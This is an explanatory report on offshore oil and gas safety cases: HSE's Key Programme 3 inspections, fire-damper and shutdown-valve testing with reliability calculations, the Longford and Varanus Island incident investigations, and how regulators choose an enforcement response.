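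"Fully compliant" means meeting the legal minimum, and "broadly compliant" means meeting most of it. Each topic gets its own score, so a platform might get 20 for its cranes and 50 for its temporary refuge. Averaging them to 35 would hide a problem with the refuge that could kill people.

### Key Programme 3

Between 2004 and 2007, HSE used a common method to inspect nearly 100 offshore installations run by 33 operators, in an exercise it called Key Programme 3 (KP3). Powell (2008), who was head of HSE's Offshore Division, explains the background in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*. Low oil prices in the 1990s had led companies to cut staff and maintenance, many platforms were at or past their intended life, and equipment or structural failures had killed two people in 2002.

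The inspectors looked at how operators maintained their safety-critical elements and at the general condition of the plant. *Managing fire and explosion hazards on offshore ageing installations* (Holmes, Connolly and colleagues, 2009) lists fire pumps, gas detectors, water-spray systems, ventilation dampers and emergency shut-down valves among the equipment tested.

HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* describes the scoring. A team of three, normally two specialists from different disciplines and a regulatory inspector, gave each topic a traffic-light rating. Green meant compliance, amber an isolated failure or incomplete system, and red a major failing. White meant that nobody had tested the item or there was no evidence, so untested equipment did not count as sound. A committee later reviewed the reports and gave each platform one overall rating per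 topic.

Offshore Technology reports that 58% of installations were rated red or amber for the physical state of the plant. It also reports that 16% were red, but doesn't make clear whether that means 16% of all the installations or of the 58%. Holmes and colleagues report that inspectors considered the plant poor on more than half of the installations. "Poor" here seems to include amber, so it covers manageable weaknesses as well as breaches of the law.

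HSE targeted its inspections, so the 58% may not apply to the whole industry. But the programme covered about 40% of British installations, so even if every installation HSE left out had been in good condition, about 23% of the total would still have been red or amber.

The programme also found that many performance standards were too generic to measure equipment against. Some companies used the same standard on all their platforms even though the equipment differed. Acceptance criteria, such as a maximum closing time for a valve, were often missing, so managers onshore could not tell whether their safety-critical elements met the standards.

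Performance varied considerably between companies, and often between platforms within the same company. Even management practices varied, though they don't deteriorate with age as equipment does. An inspector who finds good testing on one platform therefore can't assume that testing is equally good on the company's other platforms, even if they share a management system and much of the text of their safety cases.

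The mobile drilling rigs in the programme did better than production platforms on most topics. Powell suggests several reasons, including simpler equipment, a resale value worth protecting, income that depends on the rig being ready for work, and extensive audits by the companies that hire the rigs. A production platform earns money by keeping oil and gas flowing, which leaves less opportunity for repairs. The comparison covers only ten rigs, and even they had worrying problems with ventilation, doors and water sprays.

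HSE served improvement or prohibition notices over the condition of installations 18 times between March 2005 and October 2007. The industry's trade association replied that the platforms were not unsafe, since HSE would have had a duty to shut them down if they were, but accepted that operators had cut maintenance too far in the 1990s. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) mentions a backlog of 26,000 hours of non-routine work, which would take 13 people about a year.

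### The fire dampers

During KP3, inspectors tested a common safety-case claim about fire dampers, which close inside the temporary refuge's ventilation ducts to keep out flames, smoke and gas. The refuge usually has to protect people for about an hour. According to HSE's *Testing regime for offshore TR-HVAC fire dampers & TR pressurisation requirements* (2006), many safety cases quoted an availability of about 99%, meaning that the dampers would close on 99 out of 100 occasions. Of the 17 ventilation systems tested, eight had serious defects and another five had minor ones, and in most cases the dampers had failed to operate as designed.

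Suppose that each system really had a 1% chance of failing, that systems failed independently and that every serious defect meant a failure to close. The chance of at least eight failures among 17 would be

Σ C(17, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(17 − *k*), adding the terms from *k* = 8 to *k* = 17.

The chance of eight or more failures is then about 2 in a trillion. But the 99% might apply to each damper instead of the whole system. If a system has six dampers and fails when any one of them does, its chance of failing is 1 − 0.99^6, or 5.9%, and the chance of eight or more failures rises to about 2 in a million.

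Neither figure should be taken literally, because the assumptions are doubtful. Changing them one at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | 99% applies to each system | 99% applies to each of six dampers |
|---|---|---|
| All eight serious defects were independent failures to close | 2 in a trillion | 2 in a million |
| Only five of the eight were failures to close | 6 in 10 million | 2 in 1,000 |
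| Inspectors had picked out every failed system from a group of 100 | 8 in a million | 23% |
| Failures were linked in the worst possible way | At most 2% | At most 13% |

The last row matters because independence is the weakest assumption. Dampers on different platforms may share a design, a contractor or a poor maintenance routine. SINTEF's *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, a Norwegian report on linked failures, has a section on fire dampers. If 17 systems each have a 1% chance of failure, they will average 0.17 failures per round of testing, however strongly their failures are linked. Eight or more can therefore fail in at most about 2.1% of rounds, because a higher rate would push the average above 0.17.

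The 23% figure assumes that the inspectors had the remarkable foresight to choose 17 systems that included every failing one, leaving none among the other 83. Some of the 17 safety cases may also have quoted a figure lower than 99%. Still, it is very hard to believe that these systems were as reliable as is usually claimed. Eight of the 17 failed, a rate of 47%. With six dampers per system, that rate is consistent with each damper closing about 90% of the time.

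### Why the test interval matters

A damper that seizes the day after a test stays broken until the next one, unless there is a fire first. On average a failure happens halfway between tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval. This gives a simple approximation:

unavailability = failure rate × test interval / 2

Suppose a damper fails once every ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year. With a test every three months, or 0.25 years, it is unavailable 0.1 × 0.25 / 2 = 1.25% of the time. A system that needs six such dampers is unavailable about six times as often.

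| Interval between tests | One damper unavailable | System of six unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.25% | 7.5% |
| One month | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| One week | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Monthly tests are enough for 99% availability from one of these dampers, but not from the system of six. In its sheet, HSE recommends moving the dampers at least monthly and, in a later passage, testing them weekly, perhaps during the usual muster exercise. It asks operators to justify monthly testing with several years of data.

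The formula assumes that tests reveal every failure, that the crew makes repairs at once and that the failure rate stays the same. Because of the last assumption, the formula underestimates the risk of long test intervals. HSE warned that three months between tests was too long because damper hinges can corrode until they seize. Frequent tests can prevent failures as well as reveal them, because moving the blades helps to keep them free.

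### Records that mislead

A damper can have a long record of successful tests and still fail to keep out gas. One reason is that staff may test it with a "forced" signal, which goes from the control room to the damper and bypasses the detector. This can reveal seized hinges, but it does not test the full loop. HSE knew of several systems whose detectors took minutes to respond to gas in the air intake, probably because the fast air flow diluted the gas and kept it away from the sensors. Under the standard HSE cites, a damper should close within two to four seconds of the signal. Staff using a forced signal could therefore record a three-second closure on a system that would let in gas for several minutes.

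Suppose half of the failures in the earlier example occur in the detectors and wiring. A crew forces the signal every week and does a full-loop test once a year. With weekly tests, the damper contributes only about 0.05% to unavailability, but the detectors and wiring, which are tested once a year, contribute 0.05 × 1 / 2 = 2.5%. The system would miss the 99% target even though the log would contain dozens of passes a year.

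Valve records had different faults. HSE's *Pipeline Riser emergency shut down valves* describes inspections of pipeline shut-down valves in 2006 and 2007. When some valves failed their first test, the crew retested them until they passed. The crew then carried on as normal, without reviewing the standard or testing more often. A valve that closes in time on only half its attempts has a 94% chance of passing at least once in four independent attempts.

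Inspectors also found missing data, and paper records that disagreed with computer records. Operators did some leak tests at pressures far below the pipeline's maximum and made little or no attempt to work out what the leak would be at full pressure. Some results had no units, so nobody could tell whether the leak was within the limit. In December 2007 HSE wrote to every pipeline operator, asking each to review its own testing.

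Operators must report failures of riser emergency shutdown valves to HSE, whether they happen in a test or a real emergency. HSE's *Investigations into the underlying causes of failures of offshore riser emergency shutdown* identified about 180 cases. If an operator records only the final, successful attempt to close a valve, the earlier failure is missing from both its own log and HSE's total. An inspector can catch this by comparing the closures recorded in the control system with the tests in the log. If the system shows five closures on a day with one recorded test, the operator would need to explain the difference.

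Accurate records are not enough if nobody acts on them. After an oil or gas leak on a fixed platform, Step Change in Safety (2014) published a recommendation to investigate why the operator had recorded two emergency valves as failed but had not dealt with them adequately.

### What later inspections found

HSE reviewed the industry's progress in 2009 and, according to Energy Voice, found platforms in better condition, with operators replacing old plant and repairing structures. But some performance standards still could not be measured effectively, two years after KP3 had raised the problem. HSE's *Ageing and life extension of offshore installations* describes another programme, run between 2011 and 2013, which found strengths and areas that needed more attention.

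Large maintenance backlogs persisted on some platforms. Offshore Engineer (2016) reports that HSE served a notice on BP over its Bruce platform in November 2014 because the company had not considered the combined effect of its backlog on safety. A slow valve and a faulty gas detector are much more dangerous together, but an inspector who checks them separately could miss this because each postponed repair may look tolerable by itself.

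HSE rated a quarter of offshore topics poor or very poor in 2019, and 30% in 2020. According to Moore, the figure was also 30% in 2024, when it included topics rated "unacceptable". The 2024 inspections found 616 instances of non-compliance across 102 installations, most often in maintenance, followed by the control of work. HSE issued 21 improvement notices and two prohibition notices that year, and nobody died offshore.

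HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) reports the same kinds of mismatch in isolation, the sealing off of part of a plant before people work on it. Inspectors found risk assessments that missed trapped fluids and sources of pressure, and electronic systems that encouraged staff to copy and paste from earlier jobs. One of HSE's specialists told The Chemical Engineer, in *HSE highlights ‘inadequate’ offshore isolation practices*, that the problem was people not following procedures, rather than the procedures themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, because HSE also found company standards that were weaker than its own guidance, so a crew could follow them and still work unsafely.

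HSE inspected 13 production operators from 2022 to 2024 to see how their senior managers were handling major hazards. HSE (2025) credits the programme with major safety improvements, though this is the regulator's assessment of its own work. In Australia, NOPSEMA (2026) reports no deaths in 2025 and injury rates close to a five-year low, but injury rates are weak evidence of whether emergency valves work.

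### Do audit scores predict accidents?

In a 1988 study, H. S. Eisner and J. P. Leger examined the International Safety Rating System, a commercial scheme under which auditors awarded stars to South African mines for their safety management. They compared the ratings with rates of death and serious injury, and found little evidence that mines with more stars were safer. One possible reason is that an auditor can give full marks to a training programme without knowing how people work underground.

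Offshore inspectors look more closely at equipment, so their scores could predict accidents better. Moore treats the scores as "leading indicators" that show where safety is heading, and Jamieson and Yasinskiy call poor scores weak signals of a major accident. Neither paper tests whether platforms with poor scores later have more accidents.

National incident totals do not follow the scores. Between 2019 and 2020, the share of poor ratings rose while reports of dangerous occurrences fell from 218 to 172. Britain had about 60 significant oil and gas leaks a year at the time of the 2009 review. OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) gives the industry trade association's unvalidated figures of 27 for 2024 and 19 for 2025, with no major leaks in either year. The share of poor ratings, however, was no lower in 2024 than in 2020.

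This is weak evidence against the scores. Fewer people worked offshore during the pandemic in 2020, and the industry has shrunk since 2009. HSE also concentrates on poor performers, so the share of poor scores could stay at 30% while the industry improves. A fair test would compare individual platforms.

HSE has the data to test whether platforms with poor scores for preventing leaks go on to leak more often. Suppose 30% of platforms had a poor score and then leaked at twice the rate of the others. About 21 of the 46 significant leaks in 2024 and 2025 would then have happened on those platforms. If the scores were unrelated to leaks, the expected number would be about 14, and chance would produce 21 or more only about 2% of the time. Two years of leaks could therefore reveal an effect of that size, though a smaller one would take longer to detect. Major accidents are far too rare for the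 same test.

Even an accurate score might fail such a test. If a poor rating leads the operator to repair its pipework and this prevents a leak, the rating looks like a false alarm. The comparison should therefore allow for what the operator did after the inspection.

The score and the outcome also have to concern the same hazard. Poor maintenance of pipes should lead to more leaks, but a seized fire damper does not cause a leak or a fire. It matters only when smoke reaches the air intake, and then it may determine whether the people in the refuge survive. Damper tests, however accurate, would therefore have no obvious relation to the number of leaks. For the same reason, years without a major fire are poor evidence that the dampers work.

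## Investigating an incident against the safety case

An incident tests the barriers in a safety case without warning, and often more severely than an inspector would risk. The investigator compares what each barrier did with what the operator had written about it, then finds the reasons for any differences.

### From the safety case to the cause

Suppose a fire breaks out on the gas platform, and the pipeline feeds it for longer than the safety case predicted. The investigator first secures the version of the case in force at the time, along with any risk assessment or written consent that temporarily changed it. The operator may soon revise the case, and a later version would be the wrong standard for judging the incident. The investigator also needs to protect the control system's log and the valves, because a well-meant repair can destroy the evidence. NOPSEMA's inspectors keep similar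 records even for modest incidents. NOPSEMA's *Minerva Field Management and Decommissioning* (2025) concerns plastic fittings that fell into the sea while a contractor was removing a pipeline. It contains a timeline, refers to the operator's environment plan and ends with a register of documents.

Next, the investigator lists every barrier the case claimed for this event. Most of the list should already exist, because NOPSEMA requires a safety case to identify the safety-critical aspects of a facility, both technical and managerial. For the pipeline fire, the list would include the detectors, the shut-down valves, the temporary refuge, the six-monthly tests and the person responsible for acting on a slow valve. Writing the list before the interviews makes it harder to overlook a barrier that nobody mentions.

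The investigator then establishes whether each barrier worked, failed or was not needed, and works backwards from every failure. If a valve failed, for example, the investigator asks when somebody last tested it, who saw the result, and whether it had ever met its standard. The answers lead to one of four findings.

| Finding | On the gas platform | Operator | Document | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
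| The claim was false when written. | The valve took 45 seconds even when new. | Recheck other claims from the same source. | Correct the claim and anything that relied on it. | Ask why nobody caught it before acceptance. |
| The claim was true, but practice drifted. | The valve once closed in 18 seconds, but nobody has tested it for two years. | Find out why the tests stopped. | Often needs no change. | Look for the same lapse on the operator's other sites. |
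| Practice matched the case, but the argument was wrong. | The valve closed in 30 seconds, and that was too slow. | Change the control. | Rework the argument. | Check other accepted cases that use the same argument. |
| The hazard was not in the case. | Gas also came from a drain line that nobody had considered. | Repeat the search for hazards with people who run the plant. | Add the hazard and its controls. | Warn other operators. |

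A single accident can produce all four findings, so it is better to classify each failed barrier than the accident as a whole.

A pipeline leak described in a NOPSEMA safety alert illustrates the first kind. The design called for a corrosion-resistant lining inside the connecting pipe, but about 100 millimetres of it was missing where the pipe leaked. If a safety case described that pipe as lined, the description was false however carefully the pipe was operated. The Nimrod safety case contained the same kind of error, because it referred to a fire suppression system that did not exist.

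Drift from the safety case and a wrong argument in it can be hard to tell apart, because in both cases the records may show a respectable maintenance system. In *Moving Forward from Assessment to Inspection*, Scott (2001), an HSE inspector, describes two incidents at British major-hazard sites and asks whether reading a safety report would have revealed the problems beforehand.

In the first incident, two welders suffered burns while repairing a leak of toxic, flammable gas. An isolation valve would not close because nobody had maintained it, and the permit for the job even noted that the valve was "passing gas". This was drift, because the company had a detailed, computer-based maintenance system but did not follow it. Part of the argument was also wrong, because the job depended on balancing gas pressures with instruments that were not accurate enough.

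In the second incident, 20 tonnes of hydrochloric acid escaped from a storage vessel after two bolts on a flange corroded through. The company had inspected the inside of the vessel more often than its schedule required. But the inspection procedure left out flanges, and painters had recently covered the corrosion, so telling staff to follow the procedure more carefully would not have prevented the leak.

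Scott thought assessors would probably have missed both problems on paper, but inspectors on site would have had a good chance of finding them.

### Near misses and small releases

Major accidents are too rare to provide enough lessons. *Offshore Petroleum Safety Regulation* (Bills and Agostini, 2009), a review commissioned by the Australian government, gives figures from the National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority (NOPSA), NOPSEMA's predecessor. Operators reported no deaths between January 2005 and June 2008, but in the last of those years they reported 299 dangerous occurrences. NOPSA judged that 47 of them could have caused death or serious injury.

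The same procedure works for these smaller events. NOPSEMA's published records include a formal investigation into a release of only about 2.5 kilograms of gas at the Cobia facility in 2013. NOPSEMA (2022) describes boiler fuel pipes that inspectors found were thinner than the minimum allowed. The inspection worked as a barrier, but an investigator should still ask why it didn't find the corrosion before the pipes fell below the limit.

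Near misses help only if the operator acts on them. In 2017 a corroded piece of pipe weighing almost 4 kilograms fell 8 metres on the *Northern Endeavour*, an oil production vessel in the Timor Sea, and landed within 1.5 metres of a worker. *Cutbacks and haste spell danger on Northern Endeavour* (Milne, 2018) reports that the operator found in its own investigation that it had failed to act after a similar incident.

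Incident totals are harder to interpret than individual cases. Reported dangerous occurrences in Australia rose from 177 to 299 in a year, which could mean that platforms had become more dangerous, crews more willing to report, or both. Small events also leave some barriers untested, such as the fire dampers when a leak doesn't ignite.

### Longford

On 25 September 1998 a vessel broke open at a gas-processing plant in Longford, Victoria, run by Exxon's subsidiary Esso Australia. The explosion and fire killed two employees, Peter Wilson and John Lowery, injured eight others and interrupted Victoria's gas supply for weeks. According to BTW Media, Victoria introduced safety cases for such plants only after the accident, so no regulator had accepted one for Longford. But investigators could compare practice with the written commitments in Esso's elaborate Operations Integrity Management System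 (OIMS), which had received a favourable audit.

The Victorian coroner set out the sequence of events in *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, drawing on the report of a Royal Commission. In Gas Plant 1, the oldest part of the site, hot oil normally kept the vessel at about 100°C. At about 8.20 that morning, the oil pumps began to shut down. Cold liquid from another part of the plant kept flowing through the vessel, and by 9.30 the vessel had cooled to about −48°C, cold enough to make its steel brittle. A neighbouring vessel had begun to leak, and staff restarted the hot oil to warm it, hoping to stop the leak. The oil also reached the brittle vessel and cracked it at about 12.25. The escaping vapour drifted some 170 metres to a row of gas-fired heaters and ignited.

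Staff should have stopped the cold flow as soon as they found they could not restart the pumps. The Royal Commission found that neither the operators nor their supervisors understood the danger, because Esso had not trained them for it. The current manuals did not cover a loss of oil flow. The "Red Book", an out-of-date manual that nobody used any more, contained an instruction to shut down the part of the plant that produced the cold liquid, but did not explain why.

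The Royal Commission traced this ignorance to several commitments that Esso had made and not kept.

| Esso's written system | Gas Plant 1 |
|---|---|
| Carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) of every major existing plant. | Esso budgeted for the study in 1995, 1996, 1997 and 1998, but never did it. |
| Reassess the riskiest plants every three years. | The 1994 review left process hazards to the coming HAZOP. In 1996 Esso changed the interval to five years, which moved the next review from 1997 to 1999. |
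| Report every incident, "no matter how minor". | Nobody reported a similar loss of oil flow on 28 August 1998. |
| Assess the risks of changes before making them. | Esso moved the plant's engineers to Melbourne and cut the number of supervisors without a risk assessment. |

In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant section by section, asking what would happen if, for example, there were "no flow" or "low temperatures". Both occurred on the day of the accident. The Royal Commission found it "inconceivable" that a HAZOP would have missed the factors that led to the accident. It could find no satisfactory explanation for why Esso had not done one for this plant, even though Esso had already done them for Gas Plants 2 and 3.

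The danger of losing the hot oil was therefore a hazard missing from the documents, because Esso had not done what those documents required. The operators' response to alarms was a case of drift, since high liquid levels set off alarms so often that operators had come to treat them as a nuisance and did not mention them at the shift handover that morning.

The postponed review is harder to classify because Esso had already relaxed its rule, and so did not break it in 1997. An auditor checking practice against the current rule would have found nothing wrong unless they also asked what had changed since the previous version and whether anyone had assessed the effect.

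An audit before such an accident can be favourable because an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for hazard studies, and that staff follow it at most plants, without noticing the exception. If Esso had listed its plants on one page with the date of each one's study, the missing study for Gas Plant 1 would have been obvious. The system's paperwork may have made such gaps harder to see. According to Oil & Gas Journal, the Royal Commission called it repetitive, circular and impenetrable.

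### Varanus Island

Apache Energy operated a hub for offshore gas on Varanus Island, off Western Australia. On 3 June 2008 a high-pressure pipeline ruptured where it crossed the beach, and the gas exploded. A second pipeline, 226 millimetres away, failed almost immediately, and others followed. Nobody was hurt, but the state lost 30% of its gas supply, at an estimated cost to its economy of up to A$3 billion.

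Here the operator had a safety case that included the hazard. The state's mines minister, Norman Moore, told Parliament that Apache's 2007 revision of the safety case had listed external corrosion leading to a pipeline rupture, a jet of fire and multiple deaths, according to Corporate Risk Systems' *New Report says Apache Varanus Gas Blast was 'Foreseen'* (2012). JNRC's *Learning Opportunity Notification (LON)* (2024), a summary of the official investigations, explains what went wrong with the barriers.

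| Barrier | Apache's documents | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-corrosion coating | The risk assessments recognised that detached coating would leave bare, wet metal at the beach. | The coating there was damaged or detached. |
| Cathodic protection, which slows corrosion electrically | The pipeline management plan relied on metal anodes under the sea. | The anodes could not reliably protect a pipe in sand that was sometimes wet and sometimes dry. |
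| Inspection | The risk assessments recognised that only digging, or sending a measuring device through the pipe, could reveal its condition. | No device had been through the pipe in 15 years of operation. |
| Isolation valve | The risk assessment overlooked the valve's position. | The valve could not isolate a rupture on the shore, so 100 kilometres of pipeline could feed the fire. |

The emergency shutdown worked, and all of the roughly 150 people on the island had reached safety within 20 minutes. An investigator should credit the operator for that, but not for the wind direction, which limited the damage, or for nobody being near the beach. An embankment also deflected the flames upwards. To rely on the embankment in future, the operator should name it in the safety case and maintain it.

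The finding about cathodic protection is of the third kind, because the system worked as far as its design allowed but the argument that it would protect the beach crossing was wrong. Apache appears to have checked the undersea section and assumed that the results applied to the shore.

Corrosion had reduced the pipe wall from 11 millimetres to 1.5, according to *The Varanus Island gas explosion that shook the WA economy* (Milne, 2018). The design allowed for 3 millimetres of corrosion. If the pipe lost metal steadily over its 16 years, it lost about 0.6 millimetres a year and used up that allowance in about five years. In that case, any inspection of the bare metal after 1997 would have revealed a serious problem. Apache maintained that the corrosion was unusual, isolated and highly accelerated. If most of it happened in the last year or two before the explosion, an inspection in 2004 might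 have found little. But part of the pipe's outer concrete coating was visibly missing by 2004, which gave Apache a reason to inspect the metal underneath.

Several public bodies had checked parts of the operation. The state's Department of Industry and Resources was responsible for the pipelines, but it had lost many experts to NOPSA and paid NOPSA for technical help. JNRC notes that NOPSA's audits had found shortcomings in Apache's own audits of critical equipment. NOPSA inspected the plant again in March 2008 and made four recommendations, which the state government refused to release, according to the left-wing World Socialist Web Site (2008). SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Corrosion at Varanus Island* (2008) reports that a state official wrote in July 2007 that a five-year review did "not objectively demonstrate" that a pipeline met its licence conditions, though a government spokesman said the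 letter concerned a pipeline on the mainland. None of these checks is known to have measured the pipe at the beach. Business News describes another review, by the Lloyd's Group, which judged the plant's general condition acceptable and found inspection records for all the equipment it reviewed, but this does not show that other equipment had been inspected.

Bills and Agostini called the regulatory arrangements a "confusing mishmash" and thought NOPSA's audits were too shallow, particularly for pipelines that held large amounts of gas under pressure. In a separate report on the explosion, they concluded that the risk was "not only foreseeable but to some extent foreseen", according to Business News. Apache disputed this, saying that it had reasonable grounds to believe the pipeline was in good repair, and that the investigators had not seen all the evidence. This does not explain why Apache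 had not measured the pipe at a place that its own risk assessments described as high-risk.

### Hindsight, lawyers and regulators

Investigators know the outcome, which makes early warnings look clearer than they were. To guard against this, they can state the date each criticism applies to and list what somebody could have known by then. The missing concrete at Varanus Island is a fair basis for criticism because people could see it four years before the explosion. Investigators can also examine similar equipment that did not fail. If other beach crossings with the same protection are sound, investigators need to explain what was different about the one that failed. If the others are also badly corroded, the operator needs to deal with them urgently.

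Companies facing lawsuits have reasons to limit what they write down or hand over. After Longford, a draft report by Exxon's own investigators called the missing HAZOP a contributing factor. The final version did not mention it, and nobody gave evidence to explain why. Apache went to the Federal Court over the Varanus Island inquiry's use of documents that the state had obtained under its pipelines law. In May 2009 the court ruled that the state had handed them over for a purpose the law did not cover. The state had meanwhile appointed both investigators as inspectors under that law so that they could finish. They completed their report in June 2009, but the public, including other operators with pipelines crossing beaches, could not read the full findings until May 2012, after years of litigation. By then the state had withdrawn its prosecution over an old variation to the pipeline licence,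 according to Business News' *State drops Varanus prosecution* (2012).

Bills and Agostini recommended a national body that would investigate serious incidents and near misses without assigning blame, so that safety lessons were not "hostage to legal action". Bills ran the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which already investigated transport accidents this way. The regulator would keep its powers to investigate and prosecute. Two investigations would cost more, and the investigators might compete for the same witnesses, but witnesses may speak more frankly to someone who isn't collecting evidence against them.

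A regulator may have to investigate an accident that it could have prevented. NOPSA carried out the first Varanus Island investigation on behalf of the state department, so the two bodies whose oversight was in question were investigating together. The terms of reference did not cover regulatory oversight. Moore, whose party had just won office, criticised the previous government for this in WA Government's *Minister releases full report into Varanus Island gas pipeline explosion*. He had a political motive, but the later investigation did criticise both state and federal regulators. At the very least, nobody who assessed or inspected an installation should decide whether the regulator missed something there.

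### Do operators usually miss their own standards?

As a regulator, Wilkinson had a stake in his claim that accidents usually happen because standards were not met, and rarely because the controls were incapable of working. He acknowledges that the regulator would also deserve blame if it had accepted a control that clearly could not do its job.

One analysis of many incidents bears on his claim. Bills and Agostini cite NOPSA's figures for the root causes of gas releases from the upper parts of Australian facilities between January 2005 and June 2008:

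| Root cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Too little preventive maintenance | 16.3% |
| Faulty equipment or components | 15.8% |
| Poor procedures, or staff not following them | 14.0% |
| Design of the equipment | 12.7% |
| Other causes, including management systems and quality control | 41.2% |

These categories do not separate the two explanations. NOPSA combined staff ignoring a good procedure, which would support Wilkinson, with poor procedures, which would count against him. Poor maintenance is also ambiguous, because a crew may have skipped the schedule or the schedule may have left something out, as it did for the acid vessel. The share of causes that supports Wilkinson would be 87% if everything except design counted as a missed standard, but 16% if only maintenance did. The figures also cover gas leaks in general, few of which become major accidents.

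The welders' accident fits his claim well, and Longford mostly fits, because Esso never did a study that its own rules required. The acid leak does not fit, and Varanus Island counts against the claim, because following the plan more carefully could not have made the undersea anodes protect the beach. These four cases cannot show which pattern is usual, because people wrote about them for being instructive.

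His claim also becomes impossible to refute if the standards are broad enough. Esso's system was supposed to "ensure hazards are identified", so any accident from an unidentified hazard would count as a missed standard. To test the claim fairly, an investigator would consider only specific commitments, such as testing a valve every six months, and check whether keeping them would have prevented the accident.

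It would also need a comparison with sites that had no accident. HSE's inspectors found hundreds of breaches offshore in 2024, a year without a death, so a determined investigator will find one almost anywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of sites that had accidents had missed a maintenance commitment. If 75% of similar sites without accidents had missed one too, then missing one made an accident only about 1.3 times as likely:

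(0.80 / 0.20) / (0.75 / 0.25) = 1.3

If only 20% of the other sites had missed one, the same calculation gives an odds ratio of 16, which is close to the ratio of risks when accidents are rare. An investigator who visits only the sites that had accidents would see the same 80% either way.

Wilkinson is probably right that missed standards are common before accidents, but there is not enough evidence to call them the usual cause. Regulators could find out more by sorting the failed barriers in every gas release into the four kinds, and comparing the platforms that leaked with similar ones that did not. Until then, inspectors would be taking a risk if they checked only whether operators follow their safety cases. On Varanus Island, such a check could have confirmed that the undersea readings were in order while the pipe on the beach corroded.

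## Acting on a mismatch

Suppose an inspector finds that one of the gas platform's valves takes 40 seconds to close, although the safety case allows only 30. The operator could repair the valve or ask to change the limit. The regulator could let production continue in the meantime, restrict it or stop it, and might also prosecute. The right choice depends mainly on how much danger the extra ten seconds add and whether anyone concealed the delay.

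### Choosing a response

When an operator breaches its duty to conform, HSE bases its response on the "risk gap", the difference between the risk people face and the level the law accepts. *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019), which OMAR wrote for its inspectors, links the size of the gap to an inspection score and a starting point for enforcement. Inspectors can depart from these if they state their reasons. A critical valve that is a few seconds too slow may therefore justify stopping production, while an organisation chart that is years out of date may deserve only a letter.

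| Response | The site is worse than its case | The site is better than its case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the site | The usual answer: repair the valve. | Unnecessary, and harmful if the crew drops a good practice to match the text. |
| Correct the document | Only if a new analysis shows that the slower valve is safe enough. | The usual answer: write the good practice into the case, which makes it binding. |
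| Restrict or stop operation | When people would be in serious danger before the repair, and temporary precautions cannot protect them. | Hardly ever. |
| Prosecute | When the danger was serious, or the operator misled the regulator or ignored earlier findings. | Hardly ever, because nobody is worse off. |

Correcting the document is usually the cheapest response, so it is easy to abuse. If the operator raised the limit to 45 seconds, the valve would pass its next test without being repaired. HSE expects operators to set realistic limits and to submit a revision when their arrangements need to change, and it does not normally exempt them from the duty to conform. Before raising this limit, the operator should have to redo the fire calculations with 45 seconds and show that people in the temporary refuge would still survive.

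The choice is more awkward when a site's practice is better than its safety case. If the crew tests the valves every month but the case commits the operator to only one test a year, the regulator would like monthly tests in the case. The operator may resist, because missing a month would then be an offence. A reasonable compromise is to commit to the longest interval at which the safety argument still holds, perhaps three months, and leave the crew free to test more often. The inspector should check the maintenance log before agreeing to this, since the operator's account of good practice that isn't in the case may also be wrong.

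A regulator deciding whether to prosecute should consider intent as well as danger. HSE treats an intentionally misleading case as a serious contravention, and dates can help distinguish a lie from a mistake. If the operator wrote "30 seconds" in June but had logged 40 in May, it should have to explain the discrepancy. An operator that finds the slow valve itself and reports it should be treated more leniently, or other operators will have less reason to report their own faults.

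Since June 2025, Australia has had more options between a warning and a criminal trial. According to the *Explanatory Statement* (2024) issued by its Minister for Resources, the 2024 regulations introduced civil penalties, infringement notices (fines without a trial), injunctions (court orders to do or stop something) and enforceable undertakings (promises that a court can enforce). For contravening a safety case, the civil penalty is ten times the criminal one, and a civil case requires a lower standard of proof. NOPSEMA can also withdraw its acceptance of a case. A facility may operate only under an accepted case, so it must then stop. That would be excessive for one slow valve, but appropriate when NOPSEMA can no longer rely on the operator's case.

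### Keeping the case current

Many mismatches arise because the site has changed since the operator wrote the case. In Australia, an operator must revise the case if it loses or removes a control that the case identifies as critical to safety, such as one of the 20 valves. It must also submit a revision every five years, counted from the day NOPSEMA first accepted the case, even if it has revised the case in between.

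British operators must revise the case before a major modification. Under HSE's guidance on the 2005 regulations, an operator could start the work before HSE had accepted the revision, but could not bring the modified plant into use. Operators must also carry out a separate "thorough review" every five years, in which reviewers re-examine the case's basic assumptions, compare the installation with newer standards and consult the safety representatives. OMAR suggests that the review team, or at least its leader, should come from outside the group that normally maintains the case.

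The operator then has 28 days to send OMAR a summary of the review. OMAR neither assesses nor accepts the review, though its inspectors may use the summary to plan a visit. In Australia, NOPSEMA assesses the five-yearly revision and can reject it. The British system therefore depends more on the operator reviewing its own case frankly, which may be difficult for a reviewer who reports to the manager responsible for the case.

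A site can drift far from its safety case between reviews without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform's fire calculations leave room for 15% more gas on board than when the regulator accepted the case. Each year the operator adds pipework that increases the amount of gas by 4%, too little to require a revision. After four years the total has risen by 17% (1.04^4 = 1.17), which is more than the calculations allow, although the operator assessed and approved every change. If the next review comes at the end of year five, the platform will have carried too much gas for about a year. To prevent this, the operator can keep a running total and revise the case when the total, not just the latest change, reaches a set limit.

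Temporary measures cause similar trouble when they become permanent. OMAR tells its inspectors to look for safety devices that the crew has overridden for a long time, and for temporary repairs with no date set for a proper repair. It also warns that a thorough review is no substitute for keeping the case up to date.

### Norway's consents and the Goliat platform

The most detailed public account of what happens after a regulator finds a breach comes from Norway, which does not use British-style safety cases. Norwegian operators apply for the regulator's consent at certain milestones, such as starting production or running a facility beyond its planned life. Consent means the regulator trusts the operator to carry out the activity according to the rules and its application. It does not approve the facility or guarantee that it is safe. Norwegian inspectors therefore compare practice mainly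 with the regulations, and call a breach a nonconformity. The regulator still has to decide when to accept that the operator has corrected the breach, a step known as close-out.

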